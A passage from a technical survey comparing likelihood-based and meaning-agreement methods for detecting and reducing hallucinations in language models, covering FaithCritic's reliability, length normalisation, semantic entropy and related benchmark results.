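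On TopicalChat, neither score helped much. The best gain was about four points, and FaithCritic still classified at least 72% of the replies as hallucinated under every method. Either few batches contained a faithful reply, in which case the oracle would also have done poorly, or the classifier could not recognise one when the supplied text was long.

### Uncertainty-aware beam search

Wan and colleagues also compared their rankings with an older method that acts while the model is still writing. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, changed the quantity that beam search maximises to:

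log p(y | x) − λ · u(y | x)

Here x is the input, y is the text so far, u is the model's accumulated uncertainty about its tokens, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens, and split it into two parts using an ensemble of five separately trained models. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the rest of the total and reflects disagreement between the models. If three models each give the same three tokens an equal chance, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each model is 98% sure of a different token, nearly all of it is epistemic.

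In their experiments, hallucination increased with uncertainty. When a model described tables from Wikipedia, human annotators found 99.0% of the least uncertain sentences faithful, 78.9% of a middle group and 41.3% of the most uncertain. In image captioning, epistemic uncertainty correlated more strongly with hallucination (0.27 to 0.36) than aleatoric uncertainty did (0.13 to 0.30). These figures pool many inputs, as do the correlations of Wan and colleagues.

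The penalty reduced hallucination but made some captions generic and left fewer sentences fluent. With one captioning model, an epistemic penalty of λ = 80 lowered the share of hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%, but 4.6% of the captions became generic. A heavy aleatoric penalty lowered the hallucinated share to 4.1% but made 28.4% of the captions generic, with sentences such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". On the tables, λ = 10 raised faithfulness from 79% to 84% but lowered the share of fluent sentences from 92% to 83%. At λ = 20, faithfulness fell back to 80% and the fluent share fell to 73%.

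In the dialogue experiment, the method barely changed the share of GPT2-small's replies that were faithful. It went from 66.0% to 65.0% on FaithDial, from 43.2% to 43.7% on CMU-DoG and from 12.1% to 13.2% on TopicalChat. Wan and colleagues infer that controlling uncertainty token by token can't effectively reduce hallucination in this task. But they set the penalty weight λ to 0.2 for epistemic uncertainty, where Xiao and Wang used values from 10 to 80. Xiao and Wang used values as low as 0.2 only for aleatoric and total uncertainty, which are much larger. An epistemic penalty fifty times weaker than the weakest one in the original experiments would probably do very little. The comparison is therefore almost no evidence about how well the method works, or about whether scoring a whole reply is better than steering each token.

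### How reliable is FaithCritic?

All of the dialogue results depend on FaithCritic, a classifier that Dziri and colleagues trained on 14,000 hallucinated replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and 20,000 faithful ones, including many that their workers had rewritten. It classified 86.5% of test examples from the same source correctly. On BEGIN, a separate set of machine-written replies with human labels, its accuracy was 71.6%, against 61.1% for a similar classifier trained on ordinary entailment data. Even the 13.5% error rate on examples from the same source is larger than the 6.4-point improvement from 91.2% to 97.6%.

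Dziri and colleagues also asked people to rate 200 replies from each of several models. For T5 trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithCritic flagged 46.5% of replies as hallucinated, while the human raters flagged 55.8%. For T5 trained on FaithDial, FaithCritic flagged 4.3% and the raters flagged 23.2%. A variant had the lowest rates on both measures, with 1.4% flagged by FaithCritic and 19.9% by the raters.

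So FaithCritic seems to miss most hallucinations by models trained on FaithDial, which Wan and colleagues used to train all four of their models. A likely reason is that FaithCritic learned to recognise a style. Many of its hallucinated examples are people chatting about their own lives, and its faithful examples are mostly replies rewritten in the voice of a careful bot. A model trained to write in this voice can get a detail wrong and still sound like the faithful examples. The 97.6% in the table is therefore probably far too high as an estimate of how often the replies were faithful.

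FaithCritic does better at ordering systems than at measuring how much each one hallucinates. Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, tested several ways of making dialogue models more faithful and had three graduate students judge 218 examples. The figures for five systems on Wizard of Wikipedia were:

| System | Flagged by FaithCritic | Unsupported according to people |
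|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no special training | 24.3% | 27.7% |
| CTRL | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| CTRL with task arithmetic | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Quark | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| CTRL with elastic weight removal | 5.7% | 3.2% |

The order is the same in both columns. On a second collection, of customer-service conversations, the two orders were similar but not identical. These models had not been trained on FaithDial's rewritten replies, which may be why the percentages match much better here.

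The longer texts of CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are a harder test. Kulkarni and colleagues compared several automatic judges with the human labels in BEGIN, using weighted F1, a measure that penalises both missed hallucinations and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. FaithCritic scored 0.83 on replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, ahead of a GPT-4 model at 0.77. It scored 0.77 on CMU-DoG and 0.74 on TopicalChat, but it did so by flagging 2,843 of the 2,950 CMU-DoG replies and 3,704 of the 3,805 TopicalChat replies as hallucinated. Another judge that flagged all replies but one scored 0.75 and 0.74. Most of the replies were hallucinated, so a judge could score well by flagging nearly everything. On a balanced sample of conversations from HaluEval, FaithCritic scored 0.49, no better than chance.

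The FaithDial results therefore deserve the most weight, and the small differences on TopicalChat deserve very little. A poor judge doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparison. If FaithCritic missed the same proportion of hallucinations whichever score had picked the reply, its errors would shrink the gap between the two rankings without reversing it. The result is unreliable only if the errors favour one ranking, for example if FaithCritic tends to miss the kind of false reply that likelihood picks. Human ratings of the selected replies would show whether this happens, but no published replication appears to have collected them.

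### Does likelihood reward copying?

Likelihood might do well when the user supplies a text because the model can copy from it. Once a model has begun to copy a phrase, the next word is easy to predict, so a reply that copies heavily gets a high mean log-probability. Copied material is also usually faithful to the source. Likelihood could therefore pick faithful replies without measuring anything about what the model knows.

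Research on summarisation, a neighbouring task, gives good support to the first step of this explanation. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) examined two summarising models, PEGASUS and BART. They separated the word pairs in each summary into those that appeared in the article and those that were new, and measured the entropy of the model's predictions at each point. On a collection of news summaries that stay close to the article's wording, the median entropy was 0.95 for copied pairs and 2.27 for new ones. On a collection with freer summaries, the medians were 1.20 and 1.75.

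These numbers translate directly into likelihood, because a token drawn at random from a distribution with entropy H has an expected log-probability of −H. If the first pair of medians is typical, a 20-token reply with 15 copied tokens and 5 new ones would have a mean log-probability of about −1.28, while a reply of the same length with 5 copied and 15 new would have about −1.94. Ranking by likelihood would therefore favor the first reply by a wide margin, regardless of the content of either.

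The dialogue evidence concerns the second step, from copying to faithfulness. Daheim and colleagues found that systems with better FaithCritic results tended to copy more of the supplied text. Human ratings showed the same trade-off, with the system that had the highest share of supported replies (96.8%) scoring 1.08 for paraphrasing and the untreated model scoring 1.19, on a scale where 1 means substantial copying and 2 means real rewording. Because human raters also judged the systems that copied more to be more faithful, at least some of the gain from copying is genuine. But the link is loose, since one system scored higher than another on faithfulness while copying less.

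Copying could also distort the judge's ratings. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) studied classifiers that rate whether a text supports a summary or a reply. On Wizard of Wikipedia, one entailment-based classifier's ratings correlated at 0.37 with human judgments and at 0.51 with density, a measure of how long the copied stretches are. Density alone predicted the human judgments better than the classifier did. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced BEGIN, found that classifiers were very likely to accept an unsupported reply if it shared many words with the source. The classifiers also did worse on faithful replies that were worded differently from the source. Neither study tested FaithCritic, but it is the same general kind of classifier, and it would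 be surprising if it were entirely free of the problem.

This could make the judge's errors favour likelihood. If ranking by likelihood selects replies that copy most of a sentence and change one detail, a judge that relies on shared words will accept too many of them. One hallucinated reply in the dialogue study was of this type. According to the snippet, Guns N' Roses had released six studio albums and sold more than 100 million records, but the model replied that the band had released over 100 million albums.

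None of the studies discussed here tests the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues did not measure how much the selected replies copied, so we don't know whether likelihood selected more copied text than agreement did. Their examples are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. For a snippet about Presley's first hit, likelihood selected a reply that repeated eight consecutive words of the snippet, including the song's title, while ordinary sampling produced a looser paraphrase. But the reply that agreement selected for Guns N' Roses also repeated six consecutive words. Agreement may favor copied text too, because candidates that copy the same sentence will entail one another.

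An easy, direct test would compare faithful and hallucinated replies from the original candidates that overlap equally with the snippet, to see whether likelihood still tells them apart. If it did not, a simple count of shared words could replace the scores, at least for this task. The advantage from copying would also disappear when a user asks a question without supplying a text, because the model then has nothing to copy and its probabilities have to reflect what it learned in training.

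## The case for ranking by likelihood

Researchers who favour likelihood argue that a model's token probabilities already reflect its confidence. They see little reason to have a second model compare extra answers, especially since that model also makes mistakes.

An early result in favour of likelihood scores comes from machine translation. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-to-English model, ran it on about 1.3 million new sentences and compared ways of detecting hallucinations. Hallucinations are rare in this setting, so they drew 3,415 translations from those the detectors rated worst and had professional translators label them. The translators found 294 hallucinations, most largely or wholly unrelated to the source. For a German sentence about moving into hotel rooms and opening the windows, the model produced "The staff were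 very friendly and helpful."

The mean log-probability was the best detector that works without a reference translation. It did about as well as the neural measure COMET, which needs one. Guerreiro and colleagues also tried a form of agreement. They produced ten more translations of each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, then measured how similar the original translation was to them. This worked fairly well, but less well than the log-probability, which needs no extra translations.

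The result is strongest for gross failures. Guerreiro and colleagues did not count a mistranslated name or date as a hallucination, although these errors most resemble wrong answers in question answering. Their agreement measure compared words rather than testing entailment. When they picked the best of ten alternatives for a flagged sentence, a separate quality model did better than the log-probability.

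### From scoring rules to the most probable answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give a theoretical reason to rely on likelihood. They start from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule penalises a forecast according to what happens, and it is proper if forecasters can't lower their average penalty by reporting anything other than the true probabilities.

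Here the forecast is a probability distribution over whole answers, and the outcome is an answer drawn from the language model. The average penalty measures uncertainty and is low if the forecast concentrates on the answers the model tends to give.

Ideally the forecast would come from a perfect model. Since nobody has one, the theory averages the penalty over all the models that the training data make plausible. This average splits into the two kinds of uncertainty that Xiao and Wang separated. The aleatoric part is the penalty when the language model forecasts its own answers, and the epistemic part is the extra penalty from not knowing which model is right. Estimating the epistemic part would require many alternative models, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it, as most researchers do. Semantic entropy also leaves it out. The omission matters because a model that has confidently learned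 something false may have almost no aleatoric uncertainty.

The next step is to choose a scoring rule. The usual choice is the logarithmic rule, whose penalty for an outcome y is −log p(y). The average penalty is then the entropy of the answers:

entropy = −Σ p(y) · log p(y), summed over all possible answers y

Semantic entropy is entropy computed over groups of answers with the same meaning, rather than over individual answers. Both kinds of entropy have to be estimated from samples.

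Aichberger and colleagues choose the zero-one rule instead. Its penalty is 0 if the outcome is the forecast's most probable answer, y*, and 1 otherwise. As with the word-for-word utility in minimum Bayes risk decoding, only an exact match counts, and the average penalty is 1 − p(y*). Ordering questions by −log p(y*) gives the same ranking and is easier to compute. Finding y* exactly would still mean searching every possible text, so they use the greedy answer as a stand-in:

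uncertainty = −Σ log p(most probable token at each step)

This is the sum of the greedy answer's log-probabilities with the sign reversed. It requires one answer and no other model.

They also argue that this quantity is easier to estimate than entropy. Suppose we want to be 95% sure that an estimate is within 0.5 of the true value. If the answers whose log-probabilities are within 0.5 of the best one hold 30% of the total probability, their formula gives ten samples. For entropy, if the log-probabilities span a range of 10, the corresponding formula gives 738. Both figures are sufficient numbers of samples, and fewer may be enough in practice, but the difference helps explain why entropy estimates from ten samples are noisy.

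The derivation doesn't show that the zero-one rule is better than the logarithmic one, since both are proper. It also doesn't favour wording over meaning, because the zero-one rule can be applied to groups of answers with the same meaning. It then gives the probability of the most probable meaning, which is close to what the agreement score estimates. Aichberger and colleagues describe this version but leave it for later work because it would need many samples. The theory therefore gives likelihood a sound basis, but the argument for preferring it to agreement depends on its needing less computation and on experimental results.

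### The sum does well and the mean does worse

Aichberger and colleagues tested their measure on trivia questions, elementary maths problems and Google search queries. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests). The models answered in short phrases and in full sentences. They compared their measure with five kinds of entropy, each computed from ten samples at a temperature tuned on separate questions.

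The greedy answer's summed log-probability had the highest average AUROC in 13 of 18 tests. The most relevant rival is discrete semantic entropy, a version of semantic entropy that, like the agreement score, ignores the model's token probabilities. Averaging the published results gives these AUROCs:

| Score | Short phrases (12 tests) | Full sentences (6 tests) | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
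| Mean log-probability | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The summed log-probability leads by a small margin and takes about a tenth of the computation. But the mean log-probability, which Guerreiro et al. and Wan et al. used, did worse than the sum in all 18 tests. On full sentences, it was only slightly better than guessing and clearly worse than discrete semantic entropy. These experiments therefore support likelihood without length normalisation much more than they support the mean.

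They also concern detection across questions. The theory assigns one number to each question, so it does not show whether likelihood can rank several answers to the same prompt.

### Adding the runners-up

The probability of one answer does not show how the rest is spread among the alternatives, which is one of the limits described in *CoCoA*. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, address this with a score called PRO, short for "probability only". It uses the K most probable answers, with probabilities p₁ to p_K in descending order:

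PRO = −log p_K − Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / p_K), summed over the top K answers

The derivation starts from the entropy and keeps the exact terms for the top K answers. Every other answer has a probability of at most p_K, so its −log p is at least −log p_K. These other answers share the remaining probability, 1 − Σ pᵢ, so together they contribute at least (1 − Σ pᵢ)(−log p_K). Adding the two parts and simplifying gives PRO, which therefore can't exceed the true entropy. With K = 1, PRO reduces to the measure that Aichberger and colleagues use.

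The software generates ten answers with a varied form of beam search and keeps those with a probability of at least α. Suppose α is 0.1 and the best answer to each of two questions has a probability of 50%. The first question also has a rival answer at 30%, and the remaining probability for both questions is split among answers at 1% each. PRO is 0.95 for the first question and 0.69 for the second, so the first is more uncertain by this measure because of its strong rival answer. The full entropy is 1.63 for the first and 2.65 for the second, which reverses the order, because it includes all the unlikely answers. Nguyen and colleagues regard those answers as noise, which is reasonable if most are odd wordings, but leaving them out means that PRO can rank questions quite differently from the entropy it approximates.

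They tested PRO on three sets of questions with five open models of 2 to 40 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs for PRO and five of the seven other scores:

| Score | Based on | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | Probabilities of the top answers | 0.739 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | Probability of the top answer | 0.715 |
| Semantic density | Similarity in meaning | 0.709 |
| Degree | Pairwise similarity between samples | 0.695 |
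| Mean log-probability | Probability of the top answer | 0.646 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups of answers with one meaning | 0.618 |

PRO came first, or tied for first, in 11 of 15 combinations of model and question set. Degree, from Lin and colleagues, is the closest of these to the agreement score, and it again did better than the mean but worse than the sum. The low figure for semantic entropy is weaker evidence, because Nguyen and colleagues computed it from beam-search outputs, whereas the usual estimate uses random samples to measure how often each meaning occurs.

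PRO's lead over the plain sum is also less general than the average suggests. About two thirds of it comes from one model, Llama2-13B, on two of the question sets. Unlike the plain sum, PRO needed about 100 questions with known answers for each combination to find the best α, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.90.

A worked example in the extended version of *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) raises another doubt. Asked for the sixth president of the United States, the model gave the correct answer, John Quincy Adams, three times, with a probability of 0.455 each time. The derivation requires distinct answers, but the published PRO score of 0.40 counts all three copies, whose probabilities add up to more than 1. Counting the answer once would give 1.36, so most of the apparent confidence in this example comes from repetition, a crude form of agreement.

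### Judges that prefer short answers

Both sets of results depend on how the researchers judged correctness. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 score was above 0.3. This score measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and penalises extra words.

Suppose the reference answer to the question about Elvis Presley's birthplace is "Tupelo". The answer "Tupelo" scores 1. "He was born in Tupelo, Mississippi" is also correct, but only one of its six words matches the reference, so it scores 0.29 and the rule marks it wrong. The longer answer also tends to have a lower summed log-probability, so the confidence score gets credit for ranking a correct answer below "Tupelo".

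Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this problem is widespread. They prove that random errors by a judge add noise to an AUROC and at worst pull it towards 0.5, without favouring any score. Errors that depend on something that also affects the confidence score, such as answer length, can change which score performs best. In tests with four models and four question sets, the correlation between length and the probability of the whole answer had a magnitude of about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for perplexity.

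They compared the judges with people by having four annotators label each of 450 answers. The measure was Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's ratings and the number of tokens in the answer:

| Judge | Kappa with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a prompt | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
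| AlignScore (a model trained to check consistency) | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| ROUGE-L recall (ignores extra words) | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 above 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1 above 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 |

The annotators agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the two best judges were about as reliable as another person. The rule that Nguyen and colleagues used was far worse. Preferring short answers was competitive with real confidence scores under word-overlap judges, but it came last under the judges that use a language model. Santilli and colleagues recommend a language model as judge, provided researchers first check it against human judgments on the same task.

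The PRO experiments show signs of this bias. With Gemma-7B on science questions, Nguyen and colleagues varied the ROUGE-L cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5. The AUROC of the summed log-probability rose from 0.73 to 0.82, while degree stayed at about 0.72 and semantic density at about 0.75. At the most lenient cut-off, semantic density beat the sum. A higher cut-off marks more of the long correct answers wrong, so it should help likelihood in this way, although stricter marking could have other effects.

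This problem affects Aichberger and colleagues' results less because they used two judges for short phrases. The sum's average lead over discrete semantic entropy was 0.019 with a word-overlap judge and 0.011 with Llama 3.1 70B, so part of the advantage remains with a better judge. For full sentences, where word overlap would have been most misleading, they used only the language model.

### Correcting for length

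The sum favours short answers, and the usual fix, dividing by length, tends to overcorrect. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, plotted several scores against length for translations, summaries and maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. Uncertainty rose with length when they used the sum and fell when they used perplexity, which is calculated from the mean. The mean therefore tends to favour long outputs, probably because tokens become easier to predict as the earlier text narrows the possibilities.

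In translation this is a bias, because translation quality had almost no relation to length. Vashurin and colleagues remove it by fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtracting the prediction from the actual uncertainty. If the line predicts 12 for a translation of 20 tokens and the actual figure is 15, the corrected score is 3. The method requires a set of past outputs but no correct answers to compare them with, and it improved detection across several scores and models.

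In other tasks, length is related to quality. Longer solutions to maths problems were more often wrong, as harder problems take more steps, and longer summaries were slightly better. For these tasks, Vashurin and colleagues add back the part of the trend that reflects quality, which they can estimate only from examples with known quality. *TokUR* (2025) found that length normalisation lowered the AUROC of log-likelihood on three sets of maths problems, and that length alone was a competitive predictor of wrong answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), by contrast, recommends normalising when answers are long, because the probability of the whole text becomes extremely small.

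Much of this disagreement comes from differences between questions. A long maths solution may indicate a hard problem, so length helps to flag doubtful questions. But the difficulty is the same for every answer to one prompt, so a preference for the shortest or longest answer is harder to justify.

### One doubtful token in a fluent sentence

Averaging can also hide the token that matters. Compare a sentence of 20 tokens, in which the model gave 19 tokens a probability of 95% and a crucial name only 5%, with an answer of five tokens at 80% each:

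| Answer | Mean log-probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, one of them at 5% | −0.20 | −3.97 |
| 5 tokens, all at 80% | −0.22 | −1.12 |

The sentence with the doubtful name has the higher mean because its 19 easy tokens outweigh the name. In a five-token answer with the other four tokens at 95%, the same name would lower the mean to −0.64. Aichberger and colleagues say this dilution is why normalising made their measure worse. The sum avoids dilution in this case, but it would still rank the five-token answer first if the longer sentence had no doubtful token and only had more words at 80%.

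One response is to look at more than the average uncertainty. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares how the entropy of the model's prediction at each token is distributed in hallucinated and faithful answers, using ten models and eight sets of questions. The shapes of the two distributions differed significantly in all 80 combinations of model and question set, even after the difference in averages was removed.

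Their Calibrated Entropy Score combines an answer's average token entropy with its highest one:

score = √(F(average entropy) · F(highest entropy))

F(h) is the share of tokens in a reference set with an entropy of h or less. If a sentence's average token entropy is higher than the entropy of 60% of the reference tokens, and its peak entropy is higher than that of 99%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or about 0.77. A single high-entropy token can raise the score even if the rest of the sentence is easy to predict.

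The practical gain is only about 0.005 in average AUROC over perplexity in the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and perplexity did better on three of the eight question sets with each model. The new score also works less well on answers shorter than ten tokens, and it can't detect a false answer that the model gives with high confidence throughout. Dilution is a sound objection to the mean, but it was not the main source of error in these tests, which used mostly short answers.

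Another response is to give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Tupelo" or "Memphis" in the Presley example. Nguyen and colleagues describe methods that use a second model to estimate how important each word or phrase is, or to find names. They consider the results only moderate. These methods also lose part of likelihood's original appeal, since they again depend on a second model that can make mistakes.

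### When probable text is poor text

A better search for probable text does not always produce better answers, because high probability does not always mean high quality. Beam search looks for probable text more thoroughly than sampling does, yet GPT-2 repeated itself in a loop under beam search in the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues.

The mean log-probability can favour an answer that gets stuck repeating a phrase. Suppose the first ten tokens average −1.00, and the model then repeats a phrase for 30 more tokens at −0.05 each, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The mean rises to −0.29. The sum does not favour repetition, but it favours an answer that stops too early. In the translation study, the mean log-probability was the best detector of fluent translations that were mostly unrelated to the source, while COMET was better at detecting repetitive ones.

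Aichberger and colleagues provide a milder test. In theory, their measure should use the most probable answer, so finding a more probable one than the greedy answer should help. When they replaced greedy decoding with five-beam search, the measure's average AUROC rose only from 0.77 to 0.78 on short phrases and fell from 0.62 to 0.57 on full sentences. Beam search also changed the answers that the judge assessed, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but they give no sign that getting closer to the most probable sentence improves detection.

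The problem is less serious when software ranks a handful of random samples, because it can only pick a degenerate answer if the model has produced one. The risk should grow with very large batches, as the highest-scoring sample gets closer to the most probable text. Wan and colleagues saw no such decline when they increased the number of samples from 5 to 20.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

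A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its probabilities estimate how often each continuation would occur. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. After this post-training, a high probability may partly reflect an answer's form or tone. The sum and the mean both use these probabilities without correcting for this effect.

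Instruction tuning may reduce the advantage of the summed log-probability. In results from Aichberger and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.023 higher than that of discrete semantic entropy for models without instruction tuning, but only 0.004 higher for the instruction-tuned versions. With the largest instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 70B, at least one of the entropy measures beat the sum in all three tests. One possible reason is that post-training often concentrates probability on fewer answers, and the entropy measures could partly compensate because their temperature was tuned for each question set. But three models are too few to separate the effect of post-training from those of size and design.

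More recent results from Villani and colleagues favor likelihood more. They tested ten instruction-tuned models and used a language model as judge. With Llama 3 8B, perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.66 over the eight question sets, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for kernel language entropy, a refinement that allows for partial similarity in meaning. With GPT-4o-mini, perplexity scored 0.67, semantic entropy 0.58 and kernel language entropy 0.64. The perplexity figures are identical to those for average token entropy, so they probably measure how uncertain the model was at each step rather than the probability of the tokens it chose. Even so, they show that a commercial model's token probabilities can still be informative after post-training, and that averaging them does not always do worse than comparing meanings.

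## The case for ranking by agreement in meaning

A model can give most of its probability to one fact without giving much to any single way of wording it. Researchers who favour agreement consider this the main weakness of likelihood. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give the example of a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" in one sample and "It's Paris" in another. The two answers state the same fact but get different token-level scores. If the model spreads its probability over several such phrasings, those scores make it look as uncertain as a model that divides its probability between Paris and Madrid.

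Comparing meanings avoids this problem. A model that has learned a fact should repeat it in different words across samples, while a model that is guessing should change its answer from sample to sample, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

### How paraphrases split the probability

Suppose a user asks when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the model's possible answers are all the same length, with these invented probabilities:

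| Year given | Number of wordings | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (true) | 4 | 15% | 60% |
| 2021 (false) | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Other years (false) | 20 | 1% | 20% |

The model gives 2019 three times the total probability of 2021, but the most probable single text gives 2021 as the answer. Ranking by likelihood picks that text whenever it is in the batch, which happens in 67% of batches of five and 89% of batches of ten. With a perfect entailment model, the agreement score picks a 2019 answer whenever there are more of them than 2021 answers, which happens in about 80% of batches of five and 91% of batches of ten. In this example, drawing more samples makes the agreement score more likely to pick the more probable year and ranking by likelihood less likely to do so.

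The example works only because the true answer has more wordings than the false one. If the 2021 answer also had four equally likely wordings, each would have a probability of 5%, and likelihood would rank every 2019 answer above them. Splitting distorts the ranking most when it is uneven, and it can be more uneven in full sentences than in answers of one or two words. The results of Aichberger and colleagues partly fit this. Discrete semantic entropy beat the mean log-probability only on full sentences, but the summed log-probability, which should also suffer from splitting, did about as well as semantic entropy there.

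### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the best-known method based on this argument. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations.

The software samples several answers and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. It takes the answers one at a time and uses an entailment model to compare each with the existing groups. If the new answer and a group's answer entail each other, the new answer joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. The software then computes the entropy over the groups:

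semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) · log P(C), summed over the groups C

There are two ways to set P(C), the weight of a group. The first adds up the probabilities the language model gave to the group's answers, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1 across all groups. The second, the discrete version, uses the share of samples that fell into the group, so it needs only the text of the answers.

In the example about Elvis Presley's birthplace, with a cut-off of 0.5, "Tupelo, Mississippi" and "Tupelo" form one group and the two Memphis answers form another. "Mississippi" is on its own because it does not entail either Tupelo answer. The discrete version gives the groups weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.05. Entropy would be 0 if all five answers shared a meaning and 1.61 if all five differed. Weighting by probability gives 1.02, but raises the share of the false Memphis group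 from 40% to 52%, because "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee" is the most probable text in the batch. The discrete version is a better test of agreement because the probability of each text does not affect its weights.

An entropy of 1.05 suggests that the model is unsure where Presley was born, which could be a good reason to check its answer. But it can't be used to choose which of the five answers to return, because it is the same for all five.

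Picking an answer from the largest group wouldn't settle the choice in this batch, because the Tupelo and Memphis groups have two answers each. Group size also gives no reason to prefer "Tupelo, Mississippi" to "Tupelo", since both are in the same group.

### From one number per question to one per answer

In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin and colleagues score each answer using the same entailment comparisons. They arrange the results in a matrix with one row and one column per answer. Their simplest score, degree, is the sum of an answer's row, which gives the agreement score. Degree breaks the tie in the Presley batch because it counts partial agreement. "Tupelo, Mississippi" gets some credit for its overlap with "Mississippi" and scores 1.39, while each Memphis answer scores 0.81.

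Degree uses only the comparisons that involve the answer itself, while another of their scores, eccentricity, also uses the comparisons among the other samples. As Fadeeva and colleagues describe it, the software treats the matrix as a network in which stronger agreement means a stronger link. It computes the network's graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the links connect the answers, and keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which reflect the main groupings. These eigenvectors give each answer a position, and answers in the same group lie close together. An answer's eccentricity is its squared distance from the average position of the other samples, so a low value means high confidence.

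In a simplified version of the Presley batch, the entailment model gives a perfect score to every pair among the three true answers and to the pair of Memphis answers, and zero to all other pairs. The three true answers then share one position and the Memphis answers share another. The eccentricity is 0.21 for each true answer and 0.47 for each Memphis answer, so choosing the answer with the lowest eccentricity gives a true one.

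Eccentricity and degree agree in this simple case, but they can differ when the entailment model misjudges one pair. If two answers both agree with the same third and fourth answers, eccentricity tends to place them close together even if the model scored their agreement with each other too low, while degree gives both answers a lower confidence score.

### Comparisons with token probabilities

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared the two approaches on six sets of 1,000 questions. For each question, they generated an answer and 15 more samples, and computed six scores from the text alone. They had token probabilities for only one of their two models, Gemini 1.0 Pro. With that model, they also tested the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the same ranking as the mean log-probability, and the lowest token probability.

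They measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect answers with F1, which balances how many of the answers it accepts are correct against how many of the correct answers it accepts:

| Question set | Type of answer | Best text-only score | Best token-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | Multiple choice | **0.81** | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC | Multiple choice | **0.95** | 0.93 |
| NQ-Open | Open-ended | **0.57** | 0.56 |
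| PopQA | Open-ended | **0.53** | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | Number | **0.58** | 0.51 |
| SVAMP | Number | **0.89** | 0.86 |

On each of the six sets, the best score was a text-only one that used an entailment model. This was discrete semantic entropy on four sets, and the average probability that two answers do not contradict each other on CSQA and GSM8K. Of the two token-probability scores, the mean log-probability did better only on the two sets of maths problems. The lowest token probability did better on the other four, which supports the objection that averaging hides the doubtful token.

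The margins are small, and the comparison favours the text-only scores, because the best of six scores has more chances to win than the best of two. On easy questions, F1 also makes the scores look more useful than they are. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82. On NQ-Open, where only 28% of its answers were correct, accepting every answer would give 0.44, so the scores add more there.

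A later version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* extends the tests to four models. Entailment-style scores again performed strongly among the individual scores, but they require more computation and worked less well when the samples varied little.

A follow-up with newer models gives a more even result. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested four models on two sets of maths problems, two sets of factual questions and one reading-comprehension set. They used ten samples per question and six scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer. The best text-only score had the higher AUROC in ten of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the best token-probability score had the higher AUROC in the other ten. Averaging over the five question sets shows how much depends on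 the model:

| Model | Best text-only score, average AUROC | Best token-probability score, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | **0.76** | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **0.77** | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | **0.78** |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | **0.74** |

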